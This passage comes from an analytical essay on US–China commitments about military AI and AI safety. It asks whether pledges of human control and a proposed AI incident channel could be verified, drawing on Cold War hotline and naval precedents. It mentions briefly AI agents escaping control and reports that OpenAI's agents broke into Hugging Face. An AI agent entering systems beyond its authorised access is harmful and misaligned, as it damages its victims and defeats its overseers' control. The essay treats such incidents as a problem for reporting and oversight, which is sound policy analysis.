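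The two accounts of Shenzhen differ much more. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported that no written statement issued after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. Xinhua reported only that Xi told Trump the two countries should prevent AI's security risks and "ensure that AI remains under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Czech site Centrum.cz noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. Xi had already called for human control of AI at the White House in September, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), so the Chinese account of Shenzhen contains nothing new.

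The governments could have published an agreed text, since on the same day they and Russia issued nearly identical versions of the declaration that repeated the old formula on nuclear war. *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks* (Ozimek, 2026) lists the declaration's other subjects as United Nations reform, fuel supplies and the legal immunity of officials. AI is not among them. Xi may well have agreed to everything Bessent described, but a Chinese official could later deny it without contradicting anything his government had published.

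| Commitment | What a breach would look like | Could the other side see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (Lima, November 2024) | A command system that can launch without a human decision | Almost certainly not |
| Talks on AI safety and a protocol (Beijing, May 2026) | One side stops attending, or blocks the protocol | Yes |
| Dialogue on risks and benefits (Washington, September 2026) | One side attends but holds back what it knows | Rarely |
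| Incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | A government hides an incident or explains it falsely | Only if it has found the incident itself |
| Memorandum on military crisis communications (Washington, September 2026) | One side does not sign, or does not answer in a crisis | Yes, at once |
| Human involvement in military decisions (Shenzhen, November 2026) | A machine starts a major operation, or chooses targets, without human approval | It would see the attack but not who decided |
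| "Joint guardrails" (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Nothing yet, because neither side has said what they are | Not yet a question |

Most of the commitments that a rival can check are promises to attend talks and respond to the other side. Commitments that would restrain a weapon are the hardest to check.

### Why human involvement leaves so little evidence

Bessent said of the Shenzhen understanding that no major operation should begin without a person and that humans should be involved in any military decision. These are different standards. If a general approved an attack on an air-defence network and drones then chose and hit 300 targets over two days, the operation would meet the first standard but not the second, because nobody took part in choosing the targets. Centrum.cz asks which standard the Americans meant. Udinmwen (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of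 military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

A better definition would not make a breach much easier to see. In a typical strike, software sorts images from drones, marks possible targets and recommends one. An officer approves the recommendation and the weapon fires. To leave out the officer, an army might only need to change a setting, and the missile would look the same in flight and do the same damage.

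Speed is one possible clue that a machine made the decision to fire. If a battery returns fire within a second, nobody can have considered that particular shot. But many warships already carry guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, and few governments would call that a major military action. A state that wanted to hide a machine's decision could also program a short delay.

An officer may be present without checking the software's recommendations carefully. If software recommends 200 targets in an hour and one officer has to approve them all, he has 18 seconds for each. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without clear rules on which decisions are reserved for people, commanders under wartime pressure could come to depend on machine recommendations. A foreign observer at a peacetime exercise might see an officer at every screen and still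 not know how carefully those officers would check the software in a war.

Nuclear history has a close parallel in Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union put into service in the mid-1980s. If nuclear explosions hit the country and the high command went silent, a small crew in a bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the surviving missiles. Designers had considered a version with no crew. The Western public learned of Perimeter only in 1993, when the American researcher Bruce Blair described it after talking to Russian specialists. A satellite could photograph the rockets but could not show whether a person still had to make the final decision.

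Even so, the Lima promise is worth something, because neither president has much reason to break it. A leader who let a machine decide on nuclear war would be giving up his power over his country's survival. In terms of the opening example, cheating offers no gain, so there is little cheating for detection to deter. The exception is a government that fears a sudden attack will kill its leaders, which is why the Soviet Union built Perimeter.

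The wider promise from Shenzhen is more tempting to break, since an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Liao said that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to make decisions faster than their adversaries. In September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the American secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, according to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). Two Senate bills meant to preserve human judgement in American military AI would, as law, be harder to drop quietly than a remark in a television interview, but neither has passed.

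### How an incident channel would have to work

Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed a way to communicate about AI agents that escape control and about cyberattacks by groups outside government, according to Arab48. A government could report either problem without admitting to an attack of its own. Officials had a recent example, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier.

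A government first needs to hear about incidents at home. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would need to make their main AI companies report serious incidents. California gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's law will allow 72 hours. These reports go mainly to state officials, but the federal government would presumably run a channel to Beijing. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. Those rules seem designed for harm to networks in China, so they may not cover a Chinese company whose AI agent enters a foreign system.

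The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other. Triolo suggested that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would have met Triolo's test if the company had been Chinese, but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold could produce so many reports that officials stopped paying attention, while a high one might leave a government to discover a foreign agent in its networks and wonder why it hadn't been warned.

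The channel would also need technical staff who could tell a malfunction from an attack, or at least ask the right questions. Triolo thought they could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. So far the dialogue is part of the trade negotiations, and its best-known American official is the Treasury secretary. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that both countries' leaders should be told quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. Technical staff would therefore need a way to reach a president within minutes.

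Each side also has to protect what it shares. A full report of an intrusion might describe an unpatched software flaw, the abilities of an unreleased model, and the victim's weaknesses. A useful first message could leave most of that out and give the time, the systems affected, the internet addresses involved, how to stop the agent, and whom to call. Triolo thought the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

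Even two honest governments would fail to notify each other of many incidents. A developer has to notice that its agent has misbehaved and tell its government, and officials have to recognise that the case meets the threshold and pass it on in time. If each of the four steps works 80% of the time, only 41% of serious incidents (0.8⁴) would lead to a notification. The lack of a notification would therefore be poor evidence either that no incident had happened or that a government had withheld one in bad faith.

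### The hotline and the Incidents at Sea Agreement

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line, which began working that August. It linked teleprinters rather than telephones, and operators tested it every hour. Each government supplied the coding tapes for its own messages through its embassy in the other capital, so neither had to reveal its more secret encryption methods.

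The hotline included no way to verify a message, but the side receiving it could sometimes compare it with what it saw. In the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and an American aircraft carrier sent planes to help. Washington used the hotline to tell Moscow what the planes were doing. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Soviet officers had some chance of seeing whether the planes did what Washington said.

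The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in 1972 after years of dangerous encounters, including two collisions between an American destroyer and Soviet warships in 1967. It told captains to keep clear of the other navy's formations, to signal their intentions, and not to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at the other's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement needed no inspectors because a captain could see and photograph a breach from his own bridge. American naval officers credited it with a marked drop in serious incidents. It could not stop deliberate ones, and in February 1988 Soviet ships bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that Moscow claimed.

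The AI channel is more like the hotline than the 1972 naval agreement, because it carries messages and sets no rules of behaviour. Its users also have less evidence to check those messages against than hotline users had. Soviet officers could watch planes flying towards a damaged ship, but a Chinese official who received an explanation about a runaway agent would know only what the agent had done in Chinese systems. A promise to keep each country's agents out of the other's hospitals and power stations would be closer to the naval agreement. The targeted country would sometimes notice a breach, but would still have to work out whose agent it was.

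American and Chinese experience with such arrangements is discouraging. In 2014 the two armed forces agreed on rules for encounters at sea, and the next year they added rules for encounters in the air. In 2023 the Pentagon reported more than 180 risky Chinese interceptions of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade. American pilots could see every interception, but that did not produce restraint while Beijing objected to the flights themselves. An AI channel would also depend on each side's willingness to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

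### Competition continues

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Nvidia's H200 remains the strongest chip China can buy under licence, and Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few while China tried to develop its own chips. Disputes over AI chips and export controls remained after the summit, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

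The restrictions may make Chinese computing harder to track as well as scarcer. When a Chinese company rents chips in a third country, the data centre's owner has records of how much it uses, and Washington may be able to obtain them. If the work moves to Chinese chips in China, Washington loses that possible source of information. The American government evidently considers slowing China more important than being able to monitor it.

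Neither government has agreed to slow AI development. In September Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up American AI to China, because a country in the lead should not do so. He put the American lead at a year or more. Before the summit he had said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi has called for human control and cooperation on safety but has not offered to slow Chinese development. A Chinese government plan from August 2025 aims for more than 70% usage of AI agents and smart devices by 2027.

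Trump's statements in November would be hard for a foreign government to interpret. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. After the summit, he told a journalist that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. The two statements are compatible if he meant rules that the two governments agree between themselves, without outside supervision. A Chinese official could also reasonably conclude that American policy was unsettled.

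### How much more is possible?

Several American specialists value the talks mainly for what Washington might learn. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials expect them to give insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That gives Beijing a reason to be careful in the talks. Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between openness and security applies to talks as well as inspections, though a delegation can control what it says more easily than a state can hide a building from inspectors.

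Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could support later ones. Sam Bresnick of CSET told VOA that the most realistic aim was to start talking about how each country sees the risks of advanced AI and what it can do at home to reduce them. This is a plausible use of the dialogue, because neither government would need to verify much if each reduced the danger from its own models for its own reasons.

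Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He argues that the United States has an advantage but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation difficult. He still thinks dialogue can help both governments understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure.

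McGuire's explanation is in tension with Bessent's claim that the talks are possible because America leads. If both are right, Washington will talk only while it is ahead, and Beijing will avoid serious limits for as long as it hopes to end that lead. Nuclear history partly supports McGuire, since the superpowers first limited their missiles after the Soviet Union had caught up. The specialists disagree only slightly. Most expect warnings and exchanges of views, and none quoted here predicts inspections soon.

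### Declarations and company pledges

Larger groups of states have also made promises about military AI. In February 2023, at a conference in The Hague, the United States and China both supported a general call for responsible military use. In Seoul in 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a more detailed document that included keeping nuclear weapons under human control. In February 2026, in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed another declaration, but neither the United States nor China did. More than 50 countries support a separate American-led declaration from 2023, but China does not.

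None of these documents is legally binding or provides for inspections. They can still help officials agree on terms, such as what human control requires. A government planning its defences against the United States or China could learn very little from them, especially because the two countries' support has declined while the documents have become more specific.

AI companies in both countries have also made voluntary commitments. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month. On 29 September six American companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors.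 The accord is voluntary, and courts cannot enforce it. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, had made voluntary safety commitments in December 2024.

Evaluators inside a company could examine internal models that satellites and customers can't see. Their reports would be most persuasive abroad when they embarrassed the company, as METR's account of OpenAI's agents did, because a firm has little reason to invent its own failures. But Chinese officials would have no say in choosing the evaluators and no access to their confidential findings. The evaluators would also look mainly for dangerous behaviour, so they might certify that a model was safe for its users without telling Beijing anything about how the American armed forces planned to use it.

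A foreign government also has to consider how long a pledge will last, since a company might drop one under pressure from competitors or on its government's orders. Some American politicians want stronger measures, and VOA quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, calling for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. A company or country that paused alone would risk the worst outcome in the opening worked example. Amodei's second and third steps would therefore need reliable evidence about Chinese laboratories, which the dialogue has not yet provided.
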